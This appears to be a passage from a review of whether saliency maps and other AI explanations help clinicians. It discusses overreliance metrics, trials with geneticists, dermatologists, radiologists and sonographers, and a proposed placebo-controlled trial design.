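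Healthy controls provide a simple test of whether a model relies on age. None of them has the disease, so their scores should not depend strongly on age, skin tone or the camera. Among 100 controls, a correlation above about 0.2 between age and the disease logit is unlikely to be chance. In a study of Parkinson's disease, such a trend would suggest that some of the Grad-CAM heat around the eyes comes from wrinkles. The trend could also reflect a real sign that resembles ageing, such as a stiller face. Researchers can find out by comparing patients and controls of the same age.

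## Whether saliency maps help clinicians decide

A saliency map can faithfully show that a network relies on real signs of disease and still be of no use to a doctor. A geneticist who has already noticed a child's turned-out eyelids learns little from a map that highlights the eyes. An unfaithful map might persuade a hesitant doctor to accept the network's prediction. To find out whether maps improve decisions, researchers have to compare doctors who see the maps with doctors who see only the predictions.

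### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is worse than one's own judgement. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a diagnosis before and after they see the advice, and checking how far accuracy falls when the advice is wrong.

For numerical estimates there is also the weight of advice:

W = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

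Suppose a sonographer first estimates that a pregnancy is 200 days old, the AI estimates 220, and the sonographer settles on 215. The weight, W, is 15/20, or 0.75. The sonographer relied on the AI too much if the true age is 202 days, but was right to rely on it if the true age is 219. W is 0.75 either way, so it measures reliance but not overreliance. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), therefore also check whose estimate was closer. They define overreliance as relying on the AI when its estimate was worse than the clinician's, and underreliance as ignoring the AI when its estimate was better.

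Both errors matter, because a map that made doctors suspicious of every prediction would reduce overreliance but also make them reject good advice. If the AI is right on a share a of cases, and its advice raises accuracy by g when it is right and lowers it by h when it is wrong, the overall change is

a × g − (1 − a) × h.

The overall result of a study therefore depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers include.

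### The geneticists' trial

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested saliency maps and region scores on medical geneticists, the people most likely to use them. They invited 124 geneticists, randomly assigned them to one of two surveys, and analysed the answers of 31. Eighteen saw only the network's probabilities, while the other 13 also saw a saliency map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

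The geneticists all viewed the same 18 photographs, three for each of five genetic syndromes and three of unaffected people. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network, a ResNet-50, was wrong about one in each group of three. The geneticists diagnosed each face and rated their confidence from −2 to 2, then did both again after seeing the AI output.

| Average change after seeing the AI output | AI alone | AI with maps and region scores |
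|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Average accuracy rose in both groups, although the rise in the group with maps was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the groups was not significant. The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference, but the standard deviations (11.0 and 12.9 points) imply a 95% interval from about 11 points worse with maps to 6 points better.

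With 31 people, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 12 points, or more than two of the 18 photographs. To detect a difference of 5 points, the researchers would have needed about 90 geneticists in each group, more than they invited altogether. The maps' effect when the AI's prediction was wrong is even less certain, with an interval from about 17 points worse to 19 points better. The trial rules out a large overall benefit from these maps, but it does not show whether they reduce overreliance on the AI.

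Sümer and colleagues suggest that the maps made the geneticists more critical of wrong predictions, since their confidence fell further than the other group's. But their accuracy fell just as much, and the researchers acknowledge that the confidence figures are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The survey also required a diagnosis for every face. In a clinic, a doubtful geneticist could examine the patient again or order a test, so a loss of confidence might be more useful there.

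A third of the predictions in the trial were wrong, far more than would be normal for the network. In the team's 2023 study, similar networks classified 90% of the test photographs correctly. If the AI were that accurate and geneticists responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the trial, their accuracy would rise by about 15 points with the AI's predictions alone and 11 points with predictions and saliency maps.

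The geneticists mostly disliked the explanations. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the usefulness of the maps at −0.44 on average, the region scores at −0.55, and the probabilities at 0.54. Their ratings of the maps and the region scores correlated at 0.93, and they used the two terms interchangeably in their comments. Nobody saw region scores without a map, so the trial did not test the effect of a ranking alone.

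A map can fail to help even when it highlights a relevant sign, as happened with one photograph of a person with Kabuki syndrome. The network gave an 89.5% probability of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, and the map highlighted the eyebrows, which have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. Accuracy fell in both groups, and fell further in the group with maps. A clinician on the team thought many geneticists might not know the eyebrow sign. Sümer and colleagues suggest naming possible signs, for example with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, instead of highlighting regions.

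The maps came from DeepLIFT, not Grad-CAM. The paper describes DeepLIFT as the best method in the 2023 study, although Grad-CAM had correlated better with the clinical signs in all three regions. A trial with Grad-CAM might have had a different result.

### Four kinds of explanation for skin disease

A much larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), did use Grad-CAM, on photographs of skin. The researchers, from MIT and other institutions, recruited 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. All four groups saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images from the training set, or a written explanation.

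The lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in photographs that covered 34 conditions. Each participant judged 12 images, and the AI was right on about 80% of them.

| Change in accuracy with AI (points) | Prediction only | Heatmap | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, all images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
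| Lay people, AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Lay people, AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Physicians, all images | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |

For lay people, the heatmap added only 0.7 points to the gain from the prediction alone (95% interval −3.0 to 4.4). The written explanations had the largest effects, both good and bad. By the formula above, all four kinds of output would stop helping lay people once the AI's accuracy fell to 61–63%.

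GPT-4V, a general-purpose AI model, wrote the written explanations. It was given the photograph and the network's diagnosis and asked to explain the diagnosis, but it was not told how the network had reached it. The most persuasive explanations could therefore have been faithful to the network only by luck.

The physicians' results are harder to interpret. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news article on the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. The averages in the preprint follow that order, but the differences were not significant. The 95% intervals for the gains overlap widely, from 16.8 to 34.9 points for the prediction alone and from 12.7 to 30.5 for the heatmap.

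Confidence rose significantly among physicians who saw heatmaps or written explanations, but not among those who saw the prediction alone or similar images. This is consistent with the concern that heatmaps make people more confident without making them more accurate, although a significant rise in some groups but not others does not prove that the groups differ.

Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. The researchers reply that medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more. The researchers also classify people as "deferential" if all their correct answers came on images where the AI was also correct. This can misclassify people who ignore the AI, because a physician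 who is right 11.5% of the time without it would misdiagnose both of two images with wrong AI predictions 78% of the time.

Half the participants saw the AI output only after making their own diagnosis, and the other half saw it from the start. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Seeing the AI output first tended to increase the share of deferential people, though not significantly among lay people. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes little effort and also gives researchers the initial diagnosis they need to measure overreliance.

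### Chest X-rays and ultrasound scans

In an earlier study, *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found that an explanation with correct clinical information can do harm when the AI's advice is wrong. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge AI advice on 80 chest X-rays each. Each person saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The advice was right on 70% of the X-rays. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which measures agreement with experts, not faithfulness to the model.

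Averaged over all the X-rays, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.

The effect of a map depended on whether its quality matched that of the advice. Highly rated maps misled people when the advice was wrong, and poorly rated maps made people doubt correct advice. Maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in these mismatched cases. When a good explanation came with correct advice, or a poor one with wrong advice, a map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.

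A doctor seeing a patient doesn't know whether the network is right. The doctor can use a map to spot an error only if the map tends to look worse when the network is wrong. This may be especially hard with faces, because a map that highlights the eyes, nose or mouth looks reasonable for almost any syndrome, including the wrong one.

Participants ranked text explanations first and maps last, below even no explanation, although text misled them most when the advice was wrong. They also thought the AI with maps was less accurate than the AI with text, even though both used the same network.

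Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of pregnancies from 65 ultrasound images. They did this alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation that used pictures and heatmaps to compare parts of the scan with scans from the training set. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The last improvement was not significant, and practice may have contributed to it because everyone did the stages in the same order.

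Some of the ten clinicians became less accurate with the explanations. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit, though such a link would be easy to miss with only ten people. Those who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who had improved.

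The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. Explanations did not significantly change the clinicians' trust, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some trusted the AI less because its explanations did not match how they judged scans themselves. Geneticists may react similarly, since where they look overlaps only modestly with a network's saliency maps.

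### Showing or withholding the map

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanations are unlikely to give doctors well-founded trust in a decision about an individual patient. They recommend testing the system thoroughly instead, both where it was developed and elsewhere. Marzyeh Ghassemi later co-wrote the dermatology study, whose written explanations illustrate this problem well.

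The main danger is false reassurance, because a map that highlights the eyes seems to show a reason for a diagnosis even if the network responded to eyeliner. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues argue similarly against requiring explanations that other software adds after a prediction. They call what these explanations provide "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

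Even if testing shows that a network is right for 90% of patients, a doctor still wants to know whether this patient is one of the other 10%. A map that highlights only a curtain or a feeding tube could prompt the doctor to check the result again, which an overall accuracy figure would not. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of the criticisms but defend explanations as part of a wider clinical process. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) takes the middle position that an explanation need only be sufficient for the clinical situation and its risks.

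There is also some evidence that explanations can improve accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

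The dermatologists saw the explanations in a second session with the same images, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again. The explanations also contained more information than a heatmap. The system, trained on dermatologists' annotations, named recognised features of melanoma and marked where they were. The result is therefore stronger evidence for naming these features than for showing clinicians a heatmap.

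For a network that makes diagnoses from faces, the case for withholding the map from doctors is currently stronger than the case for showing it. The only trial on faces found no benefit, and in the much larger skin study, Grad-CAM added almost nothing for lay people. The map might still prompt a second look, which is a good reason to run a better trial.

### A fair trial of a region ranking

Researchers should first check that the ranking is faithful to the network, because a trial of an unfaithful ranking would measure only its power to persuade. The trial itself needs at least four conditions:

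- the prediction and its probability alone
- the prediction with a region ranking
- the prediction with a saliency map
- the prediction with a deliberately uninformative map

The uninformative map serves as a placebo. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2019 study of "placebic" explanations as evidence that explanations can raise confidence without good reason. If the real map helps no more than the placebo, the benefit may come from clinicians spending longer on each face. A ranking needs its own placebo, such as the same regions in a random order.

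The placebo maps must look real but be uninformative. Clinicians would recognise random speckles as fake, and a map from another patient with the same diagnosis might still highlight the right region. A network trained on shuffled diagnoses could produce maps with the same colours and smoothness as real ones. The researchers should tell the clinicians at the start that some maps may be uninformative, and tell them afterwards which ones were.

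The trial also needs enough wrong predictions. Suppose that wrong advice makes clinicians abandon a correct diagnosis 20% of the time, and that a map would halve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 200 judgements per condition in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. If clinicians are right at first on 60% of the faces that the AI gets wrong, each condition needs about 330 judgements of such faces, or 33 clinicians who each see ten. The real number would be higher, because judgements of the same face or by the same clinician are not independent. In the geneticists' trial, the group with maps made at most 78 judgements of faces that the AI got wrong.

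The wrong predictions in the trial should be the network's own errors, because invented ones might come with unusual maps. The trial would include more errors than a clinic would see, so researchers should report the results for right and wrong predictions separately and use the formula to estimate the effect at the network's normal accuracy. Even this estimate may understate overreliance, because clinicians who notice frequent errors become more careful than they would be in practice.

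Recruiting enough geneticists is difficult, so each should work under every condition, with different faces and in random order, as in the chest X-ray study. This removes much of the variation between clinicians from the comparison. A pilot could use lay people and a task with a known answer, such as judging age from photographs of faces. Kayser and colleagues report that other researchers have used this task to test explanations.

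Besides the diagnosis, the researchers should record the clinician's confidence, time taken and intended next step. If a map raises doubts that lead a geneticist to order the right test, it has helped even if the geneticist keeps a wrong diagnosis. A survey that counts only diagnoses would not record this benefit.
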